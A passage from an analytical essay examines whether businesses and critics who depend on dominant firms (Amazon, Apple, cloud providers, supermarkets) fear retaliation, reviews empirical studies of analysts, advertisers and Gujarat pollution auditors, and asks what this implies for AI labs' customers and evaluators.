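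The staff wrote to more than 80 businesses in September 2019 and to 29 more in January 2020. They asked about competition in general and about anything the four companies had done that raised concerns. Businesses did not have to reply, and anyone could send tips through an anonymous form.

Some businesses would not answer the main questions because they feared retaliation. One company replied that its chief executive couldn't speak more publicly, and that they were probably "not the only ones that are afraid of going public". Others talked on condition that the report didn't name them. One said it would be "commercial suicide to be in Amazon's crosshairs". A lawyer for app developers said the developers feared Apple and worried that someone was monitoring their private communications. The lawyer's account is evidence of their fear, but not of any monitoring.

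Many businesses worried about speaking even in confidence. The subcommittee found that some worried because they depended so heavily on a platform that any risk of punishment alarmed them, and others because they had seen a platform retaliate against someone who complained publicly. The second reason is more worrying because it is based on retaliation the businesses had seen, but the report's passage on fear doesn't identify any of those cases.

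The report's account of its methods doesn't show how common this fear was. The staff approached about 110 businesses but wrote only that "some" declined out of fear. They also didn't say how many witnesses were anonymous. The report cites confidential sources by number, but the numbers run to at least 685, far more than the number of people interviewed, so they can't be used to count witnesses. One business's remark that it was "quite frankly worried about retaliation" by Google appears in two chapters and could be mistaken for the remarks of two businesses.

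The staff chose the 29 businesses in the second round partly because they seemed interested in sharing information, which probably favoured businesses with grievances. But the businesses that refused to take part, citing fear, gave up a chance to influence laws that might have helped them. This makes their fear more believable than that of a witness who was hoping for regulation, though some may have cited fear because it was a more polite excuse than lack of interest.

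Some dependent companies did testify by name. At a hearing in Colorado in January 2020, executives from Basecamp, Sonos, PopSockets and Tile criticised one or more of the four platforms. Sonos, a speaker maker, had just sued Google for infringing its patents. Its executives told the New York Times that they believed Amazon was infringing the patents too, but that they couldn't risk fighting both companies in court at once.

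### Amazon's sellers

About 37 percent of Amazon's 2.3 million active sellers, or 850,000 businesses, relied on Amazon for all their income, according to a survey the subcommittee cites. The survey came from Jungle Scout, which sells software to Amazon sellers, so its respondents may have been unusually committed to Amazon. Amazon publicly called its sellers "partners" but called them "internal competitors" in internal documents.

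In a later referral, the House Judiciary Committee accused Amazon of misleading Congress about whether its staff used individual sellers' data to develop Amazon's own products. The committee's evidence came from former employees and from current and former sellers, so at least a few people who still depended on Amazon were willing to give evidence against it, though perhaps only in confidence.

The American Booksellers Association, whose members compete with Amazon, drew attention to one publisher's claim in the House report. The publisher said Amazon had used retaliation to make publishers accept contracts that penalised them for promoting competition. That would be punishment for refusing terms, not for criticism. In a public dispute with the publisher Hachette over e-book terms in 2014, Amazon delayed deliveries of Hachette's books and stopped taking advance orders for some of them. More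 than 900 authors then signed a newspaper advertisement against Amazon, although most of them presumably sold many of their books there.

The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it looks for sellers who charge less on other websites and punishes them by removing their products from the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the button that most shoppers use to buy. Nearly 98 percent of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box, according to the complaint. Amazon says it is only declining to promote badly priced offers, as any shop would. The trial was due to begin in February 2027.

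If the allegation is true, sellers' fear should affect their prices. Suppose a seller charges $50 for a lamp on Amazon and could profitably charge $45 on its own website, where it pays no Amazon fees. If it sells 900 lamps a month through Amazon and 100 through its website, losing the Buy Box would cost it far more than it could gain from the lower price, so it charges $50 on both. Unlike withheld criticism, prices leave a record that economists can compare before and after Amazon changes its rules.

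### Inquiries in Germany, the EU and Australia

Germany's competition authority investigated Amazon's contracts after sellers complained. Until 2019, Amazon could end a seller's contract immediately without giving a reason. Sellers also needed Amazon's approval to make public statements about their business relationship with it, much as OpenAI's customers did under its 2025 agreement. To settle the case, Amazon agreed to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract in ordinary cases, and it greatly narrowed the rule on public statements.

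The European Union passed a law on online platforms in the same year. Its preamble lists "a fear of retaliation" among the reasons businesses don't take platforms to court, and the law lets trade associations sue on the businesses' behalf. Lawmakers evidently found the fear credible, but the preamble doesn't estimate how many businesses felt it.

According to the subcommittee, Australia's competition authority concluded in 2020 that news publishers had accepted poor terms from Google and Facebook because they had little bargaining power. It drafted a code that would require the two companies to negotiate with publishers, who could bargain as a group. Both companies openly warned that they might stop showing news in Australia, and Facebook blocked it for several days in February 2021. The block put pressure on the government and affected every publisher, whether or not it had criticised Facebook,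 but it also showed publishers how quickly Facebook could cut them off.

### Apple's warning about the press

In 2010, Apple began telling developers in its App Store rules that they could appeal if it rejected their app. It added, "If you run to the press and trash us, it never helps." Apple later removed that sentence. Apple may have meant only that its reviewers ignored press coverage, but a developer waiting for its decision could easily have read the sentence as a threat.

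In July 2020, a member of the subcommittee asked Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, whether Apple punished developers who complained publicly. Cook said that it did not "retaliate or bully people". In a statement on the House report, quoted by Daily Maverick, Apple denied that it had a dominant market share in any category. That is reasonable for phones, since many people buy Android phones, but developers whose customers used iPhones still had to go through Apple to sell them apps.

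Going to the press sometimes did help. In June 2020 Apple refused to approve an update to Hey, Basecamp's email app, because people couldn't subscribe inside the app, which would have given Apple a commission. Basecamp's co-founder David Heinemeier Hansson criticized Apple publicly for days. Apple then accepted a compromise and announced that developers could challenge its rules as well as its decisions on individual apps. But Basecamp had another successful product and a large audience, so a developer with one app and few followers might still have kept quiet.

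### Apple's closure of Epic's Swedish account

Apple's treatment of Epic Games is the best-documented case in which a platform cited criticism as a reason for cutting off a business. In 2020 Epic deliberately broke Apple's rules by adding its own payment system to its game Fortnite to avoid paying commission. Apple removed the game and closed Epic's developer account. A US court ruled in 2021 that the contract allowed this, and that Apple could also close the accounts of other companies Epic controlled.

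Epic got another chance in Europe because the EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow rival app stores from March 2024. The act also protects businesses that complain to public authorities. Apple approved a developer account for Epic's Swedish subsidiary in February, after Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, had attacked Apple's plan for complying with the act.

On February 23 Phil Schiller, the Apple executive in charge of the App Store, wrote to Sweeney. According to 9to5Mac, he first cited Sweeney's testimony that Epic had broken its agreement on purpose, then listed Sweeney's recent insults, including "hot garbage" and "horror show". Schiller argued that Sweeney's "colorful criticism" and Epic's earlier breaches together strongly suggested that the subsidiary would not follow the rules, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Apple terminates Epic Games’ developer account*.

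Fortune's *A serious violation* (2024) adds that Schiller asked for written assurance that Epic would honour its agreements "despite your public actions and rhetoric". Sweeney gave that assurance and offered more. On March 2 Apple's lawyers closed the account anyway, saying that his reply was inadequate and that his later public attacks had undercut it. Their letter also cited Epic's "past and current conduct", according to Business Insider. In public, Apple relied on the American ruling that it could close any Epic account at its sole discretion.

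Epic published the letters on March 6. Epic Games' *Apple Reinstates Epic Developer Account After Public Backlash for Retaliation* (2024) accused Apple of punishing Epic for speaking out and of warning other developers not to compete. The next day, the European Commission asked Apple for an explanation. On March 8, Apple promised the Commission it would restore Epic's developer account and said Epic had now committed to following Apple's rules. But Epic had made the same commitment two weeks earlier, so the Commission's question better explains the reversal.

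Apple might have closed the account even if Sweeney had said nothing, because Epic had broken its contract before. But Apple knew about that breach when it approved the account, unless the approval was a routine decision that senior executives hadn't seen. Spotify called Apple's new fees "extortion" in January 2024 and kept its account, but it had no comparable history of breaking Apple's rules on purpose. Criticism alone was apparently not enough for Apple to cut off a well-known company. In Epic's case, Apple treated the criticism as evidence that Epic would break the rules again.

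An AI lab could reason the same way. If Anthropic had once suspended a researcher's account and the researcher later criticized its rules in public, Anthropic could say the criticism made another violation more likely. Unlike Epic, the researcher probably couldn't get a regulator to intervene within two days.

### Cloud customers

Cloud customers are also dependent, but there is much less evidence that they fear retaliation. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic computing and storage, while Google had 5 to 10 percent.

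Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. Cloud companies charged customers egress fees to move their own data out. Software written for one cloud often needed reworking for another, and staff had to learn new skills. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds, but they still spent most of their money with one provider. If dependence alone made businesses afraid, many of these customers should have been afraid.

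But the summary of the final decision doesn't mention fear of retaliation. The CMA's provisional report, *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), runs to more than 500 pages and has long chapters on switching and licensing, but none of its headings concerns retaliation. Customers had nearly three years to raise the subject, since the communications regulator Ofcom began the first stage of the inquiry in October 2022 and the CMA finished in July 2025. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* web page lists dozens of written responses from that period.

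This is some evidence that few cloud customers were afraid, but the CMA was investigating competition and may not have asked them about fear. Customers may also have described their fears in confidence, since the CMA removes some confidential information before publication. The CMA could ask about fear directly, as another British regulator does in its yearly survey of supermarket suppliers.

The clearest claim that cloud customers are afraid to speak up comes from Google, a rival of Microsoft, the company they supposedly fear. In September 2024 Google complained to the European Commission that Microsoft made its software much more expensive to run on competitors' clouds. Zavery and Brady (2024), in *Google Cloud files complaint with European Commission regarding Microsoft’s anti-competitive licensing practices*, wrote that European customers feared retaliation "in the form of audits or worse"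 if they spoke up. Zavery and Brady didn't name any of these customers or say how many there were.

A software audit would be an effective way to punish a customer for criticizing its supplier. Few large companies know exactly how many copies of a program they are running. If a company has paid for 2,000 copies of a Microsoft program and an audit finds 2,300 in use, Microsoft can demand payment for the other 300, and outsiders would see only contract enforcement. But Microsoft also has ordinary reasons to audit customers, so an audit of a critic wouldn't show retaliation unless Microsoft audited similar customers less often.

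Google's complaint about prices was partly right. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers did. The CMA could check that claim against prices and contracts, but nobody has checked the claim about fear that way. Google withdrew its complaint in November 2025, after the Commission announced its own review of the cloud industry, but said it stood by its arguments.

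Other critics of Microsoft's licensing also had something to gain. Google helped pay for the study described in BRG's *New Report Finds Microsoft Licensing Continues to Inflict Broad Harm* (2025), which called on regulators to act. CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers, commissioned an earlier study that collected first-hand testimony from cloud users, according to Gibbons's *Are legacy software vendors unfairly distorting the cloud?* (2021). CFSL (2023), a coalition that campaigns on software licensing, made similar complaints to the CMA. Customers can complain through a group like this without revealing their names to Microsoft, but outsiders then can't easily tell how many customers share the complaint.

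Microsoft has also ended criticism by offering better terms. CISPE complained about Microsoft to the European Commission in 2022 and settled in July 2024. "It's unclear what this settlement actually resolves other than a legal threat," said an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2024). Zavery and Brady objected that Microsoft was making one-off deals with a small group of companies instead of changing its practices. Even if fear played no part in such a deal, customers outside it still have the same problem and no longer have an organised critic raising it.

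Microsoft and Amazon both rejected the CMA's findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) argues that AI services are giving customers unprecedented freedom to choose. In March 2026 both companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers switching provider and lower them for those using several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA also expects AI coding agents to make switching somewhat easier. But it saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and in October it proposed giving Microsoft a special legal status that would let the CMA impose rules on its business software, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

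The CMA's investigation of Microsoft gives customers some protection that the House inquiry didn't. *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), published by the CMA, says that the CMA can send customers formal information notices. Customers who receive one can tell Microsoft that they had to answer, which businesses that volunteered replies to the House subcommittee couldn't do. The CMA also hired an outside agency to interview customers, though the interviews are about how they buy software and whether they could switch. Before publishing its decision, the CMA shows extracts to Microsoft and others so that they can check for confidential material. That protects trade secrets, but a customer with an unusual computer system may still worry that Microsoft will recognise it from an extract.

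### How AI models compare

The table compares these markets with the market for AI models. The last row covers punishment for criticism and leaves out disputes over price or competition.

| | iPhone apps | Selling on Amazon | UK cloud services | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | One in most countries | One with about half of US online retail, plus smaller rivals | Two with 30 to 40 percent each | Three with most of the market |
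| Ease of leaving | Developers lose their iPhone users | Sellers lose access to Amazon's shoppers | Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch each year | Customers can often switch, but have to retest their products |
| Supplier as rival | Often | Often | Sometimes | Often, for example in coding and legal tools |
| Discretion over access | Apple reviews every app and update | Amazon can suspend sellers or make their products harder to find | Providers set fees, and software suppliers can audit customers | Labs can suspend customers or change prices and terms |
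| Documented retaliation | Apple cited criticism when it closed Epic's account, along with past breaches | Anonymous businesses expected it, but their statements don't prove a case | Google said customers feared it | No clear case |

AI companies' customers should generally have less to fear than iPhone developers or Amazon sellers. Apple and Amazon control access to buyers, while an AI lab usually supplies one part of a product. If Anthropic cuts off a legal startup, law firms can still buy the startup's software once it runs on another model. A developer that Apple removes from the App Store can't fix that by switching suppliers. Labs would gain more control over access to buyers if many people found software through their chatbots, and OpenAI already lets other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT.

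However, AI labs are more like Apple and Amazon than like cloud providers in how often they compete with their own customers. The House subcommittee found that Facebook enforced its rules selectively, depending on whether it saw a company as a competitive threat. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf resembled this. So if AI labs' customers are afraid, the most afraid are probably small companies that compete with the lab they buy from and have no second supplier ready.

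An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model is closer to Epic's position, because it has no other supplier. But Epic could at least rely on a European law that required Apple to allow Epic's app store.

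## Statistical studies and experiments on critics who depend on their subjects

Witnesses who describe their fear can't show how much criticism it has suppressed. Economists have tried to measure this in other trades by comparing what people publish when they depend heavily on their subjects and when they don't. The most useful studies concern stock analysts, newspapers and magazines, pollution auditors, and companies that supply British supermarkets. Only the study of auditors was an experiment; the others rely on records or surveys of people whose circumstances differed in many ways besides dependence.

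### Stock analysts and company managers

Analysts at banks and brokers forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell the shares. They can work from public documents, but talking to a company's managers helps. Managers may stop returning an analyst's calls if she tells investors to sell.

Outsiders can't observe those calls, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for their effect on forecasts. Suppose an analyst is usually the fifth most accurate of the ten who follow a company. If she recommends the shares and her next forecasts rank third, managers may have started telling her more. The study used about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts' accuracy relative to their rivals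 improved more after favourable recommendations than after less favourable ones.

The main weakness is that forecast accuracy is only an indirect sign of access. An analyst might recommend a company because she has studied it closely, and that work would improve her forecasts even if managers treated all analysts alike.

In October 2000, a US rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure began requiring companies that give important information to selected analysts or investors to give it to the public as well. The rule created a natural experiment, an outside change in people's circumstances that researchers can study almost like a trial. If favourable analysts forecast better because of private tips, their advantage should shrink once companies can no longer legally give them those tips. But the rule applied to almost every listed American company at once and arrived during a stock market crash,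 so there was no good comparison group. Chen and Matsumoto's data also ended only 20 months after the rule took effect.

Managers could still favour some analysts over others after the rule. Anyone can listen to the conference calls where companies discuss their results, but managers control who asks questions. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts of American calls held between 2002 and 2005. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and analysts who downgraded a company tended to lose access on its calls.

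Asking a question on a company's call is valuable to an analyst even though everyone hears the answer. For example, an analyst who has counted the trucks leaving a factory might ask about last month's shipments. The answer would complete her calculation but tell rivals without that count very little. Analyst Mike Mayo told a US Senate committee in 2002 that losing access to calls could put an analyst at a disadvantage.

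The transcripts record who asked a question but not who was waiting to ask one. Analysts who recommend selling may be less interested in the company and may not join the queue. The result for downgrades is less open to this objection because it concerns changes in an analyst's opinion, but an analyst might also downgrade a company after losing interest in it.

Cohen, Lou and Malloy later found the same pattern in a larger sample. In *Playing Favorites*, a draft of their study, they describe a call in April 2007 on which Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, took questions from only a few of the 11 analysts who covered it. The published version, *Casting Conference Calls*, reports that companies which called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their accounts. An investor who bet against those companies and in favour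 of the others would have earned up to 18 percent a year more than expected. The three researchers found similar evidence in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. These results make innocent explanations less convincing, because if pessimistic analysts had simply lost interest, it would be harder to explain why their absence predicted bad news.

Private access to managers also remained valuable after the rule banned private tips. In *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, Green, Jame and colleagues (2014) studied brokers that host conferences where investors meet company managers. Analysts at these brokers made more accurate and timely forecasts than analysts at other brokers. Their recommendation changes also moved share prices more, especially in the days after a conference. An analyst therefore still had something to lose by annoying a company.

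All these studies measure how companies treat analysts, not whether analysts soften their recommendations in response, which matters most for a chilling effect. The studies also depend on some analysts having published unfavourable opinions, since otherwise managers would have nobody to exclude. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) cites some older, more direct research, which found that analysts' recommendations favour companies that buy investment banking services from the analysts' employers. But a company may also choose a bank because the bank's analysts already view the company favourably.

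### Newspapers, magazines and their advertisers

A newspaper that criticises an advertiser may lose that advertiser's business. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, tested whether this risk affects coverage of car safety recalls. They compared American newspapers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014 with how regularly each manufacturer had advertised in the same newspaper over the previous two years.

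Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised with them more regularly. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which readers most need to hear about and manufacturers most want to keep quiet. A company that finds a dangerous fault in an AI model and doesn't publish the finding is in a similar position.

The main threat to this conclusion is that manufacturers don't choose at random where to advertise. They probably advertise most where many people drive their cars, and readers there have more reason to want news of a recall, which should increase coverage. A more serious possibility is that newspapers with a lot of car advertising differ in some other way, such as having fewer reporters to cover product safety.

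Newspapers that competed with others for readers showed less bias, presumably because readers could notice what a newspaper had left out, but competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse. A newspaper that has fewer advertisers to replace one it loses is in much the same position as a customer without a second supplier. Beattie and colleagues present suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls was associated with more fatal accidents. If that association is real, readers didn't get the missing information elsewhere in time.

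Reuter and Zitzewitz studied praise by examining mutual fund recommendations in five American publications between 1997 and 2002. Funds suit such a study because researchers can observe their costs and past returns, and can check later whether they did well. It would be much harder to tell whether a car magazine praised a car because the carmaker bought advertising or because the writers liked the car.

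Reuter and Zitzewitz tested whether a publication was more likely to mention a fund if the fund's owner had advertised there in the previous 12 months. They controlled for the fund's size, fees, returns and independent ratings, and for how much its owner spent on advertising elsewhere. The results differed between magazines and newspapers.

| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Did its advertisers get more favourable mentions? |
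|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28 percent | Yes |
| SmartMoney | 16 percent | Yes |
| Money | 15 percent | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8 percent | No |
| New York Times | 1.1 percent | No |

At Money magazine, an extra $1 million of advertising raised a typical fund's chance of a favourable mention from about 0.5 percent to 0.7 percent. Because the magazine chose from thousands of funds, these small increases added up. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that advertising put eight or nine funds on its yearly list of 100. At Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, advertising accounted for more than a fifth of favourable mentions.

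The pattern in the table fits the theory that bias rises with dependence, although five publications are too few to establish it. The Wall Street Journal column in the study also mostly reported news and rarely recommended anything, which weakens the comparison. Fund companies may also have advertised in magazines whose readers already liked their funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz tested this by predicting a company's advertising in each magazine from its advertising in the other two, and got similar results. They also found some evidence that companies received more favourable mentions after they started advertising. They concluded that advertising probably caused the bias, but couldn't rule out other explanations.

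Two of the study's results count against a strong chilling effect. Kiplinger's and SmartMoney also published negative mentions of funds, and neither gave its advertisers significantly fewer. The magazines seem to have favoured advertisers more by adding praise than by withholding criticism. The bias also cost readers little, because the favoured funds later performed about as well as the funds they displaced. When many products are similar, an editor can favour an advertiser without recommending anything bad. An editor has no similarly harmless way to please a company whose car or AI model has a dangerous fault.

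Independence from advertisers didn't make fund recommendations good either. Consumer Reports accepts no advertising, but the U.S. stock funds it recommended earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

Other research on the media is mixed. One study that Reuter and Zitzewitz cite found that journalists were no less likely to expose accounting fraud in the industries that advertise most. It used industry-wide figures, so it could easily have missed favours to individual advertisers. Another study found that press coverage stayed close to the tone of companies' own announcements, possibly because reporters gave such coverage in exchange for private information. This arrangement is more like a blogger's position with an AI lab, because the reporter wants access rather than money.

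Editors at all three magazines had publicly denied that advertisers influenced them. In surveys, 70 to 90 percent of American newspaper editors have reported pressure from advertisers, but most said they didn't give in. Some may have been protecting their reputations, and others may not have noticed their own bias. A survey of AI evaluators could have both problems, so it would help to compare their answers with what they publish.

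### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Normally the factory chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports them to the state regulator. The regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity, so a bad report can be very expensive.

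Auditors may lose a client by reporting honestly and attract others by being known as lenient. Under Gujarat's safeguards against this, auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

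Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new four-part system over two years. Of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
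2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which was enough to pay for the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

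Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as legal. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, they reported 93 percent of factories as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

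The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors missed or hid about two-thirds of violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one. The back-checks had also found the extra violations that auditors reported under the new system, so those violations were real. This result fits the prediction that when subjects lose control over their evaluators, the evaluators report more genuine faults.

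Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked under the new system. These firms evidently behaved differently when their incentives changed, so the result doesn't depend on better auditors having joined the new system.

About 30 percent of factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of factories that didn't submit one, the fall in false reports was still large, at 19 percentage points instead of 23.

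Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of factories under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system increased this estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

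The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from ending the auditors' dependence on factories. An auditor who didn't need to please the factory might still have skipped the measurements if nobody was checking. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had a separate effect. But the researchers hadn't randomised its timing, so something else that year could have caused the jump.

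Laziness may also explain some of the false reports. The back-checks found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, an error that fear of displeasing clients can't explain. Writing down a typical legal reading probably cost less than taking a real one. The experiment therefore corrected both the auditors' wish to please factories and their failure to do the work. An AI evaluator with a reputation for research is probably much less likely to skip the work, so ending its dependence might produce a smaller improvement.

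Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, but they cite research on credit ratings that supports a similar conclusion. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors who used the ratings. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The study did not use random assignment, but it examined large professional firms in a rich country, which makes the Gujarat result harder to dismiss as a local peculiarity.

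### Supermarket suppliers in Britain

Food companies often depend on a few supermarkets for most of their sales. Since 2010 a British code has required the largest chains to treat direct suppliers fairly, for example by paying on time and giving reasonable notice before dropping a product. A regulator, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, has enforced the code since 2013. By law it must protect the identity of suppliers who complain in confidence, and the supermarkets have promised not to retaliate.

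The regulator, the Groceries Code Adjudicator, asks suppliers every year whether they would report a problem to it. Its *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) covers the latest survey, which ran from January 12 to February 22, 2026 and received 2,689 responses. A record 60 percent said they were willing to report an issue. The most common reason among the rest, given by 38 percent of them, was fear that the supermarket would find out and their business would suffer.

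That means about 15 percent of all suppliers in the survey were reluctant to report at least partly because they feared the consequences. The figure was about 16 percent a year earlier. In 2025, 36 percent of suppliers were unsure about reporting and 6 percent were unwilling, and 38 percent of this combined group cited fear, again the main reason, according to Food Manufacture's *Suppliers still hesitant to report retail issues, despite 'no retaliation' promise* (2025). The difference is too small to show a real decline.

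Suppliers' treatment has improved much more clearly than their fear has declined. In 2014, 79 percent reported at least one problem under the code. That share had fallen to 35 percent by 2022 and 30 percent by 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026). It rose to 32 percent in 2026.

The long decline coincided with the regulator's work, but that doesn't prove the regulator caused it. The code covered every large supermarket from the start, so the survey has no comparison group of similar chains without a regulator. Supermarkets may also have improved their computer systems or become more worried about bad publicity. The number of chains under the code rose from 10 to 14, which changed whose suppliers were answering. Suppliers that a supermarket dropped after a dispute may also have gone out of business or lost interest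 in the survey, leaving those that got on better with their customers.

The survey also covers only suppliers who choose to answer. Supermarkets encourage their suppliers to take part, and have a reason to encourage the satisfied ones. The Groceries Code Adjudicator has disclosed that since 2026 the results have also helped decide how much each supermarket pays towards the regulator's costs. This could make supermarkets behave better, or make them try harder to get good answers. A stronger study would follow the same suppliers before and after a chain came under the code, and compare them with suppliers to a chain just too small to qualify.

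Interviews help explain why suppliers still fear retaliation despite legal protection. In 2025, suppliers told interviewers that the promises of no retaliation weren't working, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Groups representing suppliers also worried that a supermarket could work out who had complained. If a chain buys asparagus from only two growers and one complains about late payments for it, the regulator does little to protect either of them by withholding names.

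The survey question was about confidential reports to a regulator. A supplier willing to make one might still refuse to criticise a supermarket in a newspaper, so 15 percent probably underestimates how many would hold back public criticism out of fear. But the figure may overstate how many would avoid reporting to the regulator, because it is based on what suppliers say they would do. A frightened supplier that is losing £200,000 to late payments may still report the problem.

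### How far the results apply to AI labs

Each of these trades resembles part of the AI industry, but also differs from it in a way that could change the result.

| Critic | What the critic could lose | Closest case in AI | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Conversations with managers and questions on calls | Evaluators and reviewers who want early access | Analysts can assess a company from public accounts, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the lab |
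| Newspapers and magazines | Advertising revenue | Evaluators and consultants who earn money from a lab | Most AI customers pay the lab, so it loses revenue if it drops them |
| Pollution auditors | Fees and repeat business | Invited evaluators | The law required factories to have audits, and a second team could easily repeat the measurements |
| Supermarket suppliers | Orders from a few large buyers | Companies that build products on a lab's models | A British regulator hears suppliers' complaints in confidence |

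The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to invited evaluators, because labs generally choose them and sometimes pay them. But evaluators such as METR take no money from labs. They also publish under their own names for readers who include other experts, whereas the regulator in Gujarat barely read the auditors' reports. Public attention should make AI evaluators more honest than those auditors were, at least about results that others can check.

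AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution readings. Two teams measuring the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment can expect similar results, but two evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they used different prompts or different standards for deception. A cautious evaluator therefore has more room to soften a report without writing anything false, and a researcher would find it harder to prove that this had happened.

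The advertising studies provide little evidence about ordinary API customers, because a newspaper that publishes bad news about a carmaker may lose income, whereas a startup that criticises a lab risks losing a product it pays for. But the studies suggest that people can favour a company they need without any recorded threat, and that the effect is larger when more is at stake. A customer whose whole product runs on one model has a lot at stake, so its position is more like that of Kiplinger's than that of the New York Times.

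Researchers could adapt Mayew's method to AI reviewers without any help from the labs. They could collect launch-day reviews of 20 models by 50 writers who normally disclose early access, ask independent readers to score how critical each review was, and record whether the writer got the lab's next model early. Comparing each writer's access before and after a harsh review would account for differences in audience size between writers. If writers lost early access more often after harsh reviews than after kind ones, labs would probably be rewarding praise. The study would still miss writers who had softened every review from the start, because their access would never change.

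## Protections for critics, and how far the evidence supports them

A law or contract can protect critics by limiting the harm a lab can do to them, making punishment less likely, letting them report problems anonymously, or getting the same information to the public another way. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules for shoppers, app developers or employees, so the rules apply unevenly to people who buy from, study or evaluate AI labs.

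### Reviews and complaints

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid or penalise reviews. Congress passed it after cases such as one in which the online shop KlearGear demanded $3,500 from a Utah couple over a bad review. The act covers any "performance assessment" of a product, a phrase that describes a benchmark test well.

But the act protects only an "individual" who had no real chance to negotiate. A graduate student who pays for an API account in her own name could probably rely on it, and so could a self-employed consultant, because the act isn't limited to household purchases. A startup that buys access as a company probably could not. The act also doesn't stop suppliers from dropping customers, so a lab whose contract doesn't mention reviews could respond to a harsh one by giving the reviewer 30 days' notice. California's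 law on consumer purchases goes further and forbids businesses to penalise customers for reviews.

Extending both rules to small businesses would have few drawbacks. There is fairly good evidence that clauses restricting publication suppress information, since database researchers left out product names when such clauses applied to them. The immediate gain would be small, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms don't ban publishing test results, but the change would stop a lab from adding a ban with a month's notice. Some companies would publish careless or self-serving tests of their rivals, but requiring them to disclose their methods, as Amazon's cloud terms do, would prevent most of that.

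Article 5(6) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers, very large platform companies that the European Commission has designated, to stop businesses from raising possible breaches of the law with a regulator or court. The Commission can fine gatekeepers up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. Within a day of a question from the Commission, Apple promised to restore Epic's account. But Apple also had a separate duty to allow rival app stores, so the episode doesn't show that Article 5(6) works by itself.

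The article applies only to the services the Commission has listed for each gatekeeper, and Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI. The article therefore doesn't help a startup that loses access to Claude after complaining to a regulator. Even if the EU extended the act, the article wouldn't protect a critical blog post, and some customers that had broken a lab's rules might file a complaint just to make themselves harder to drop.

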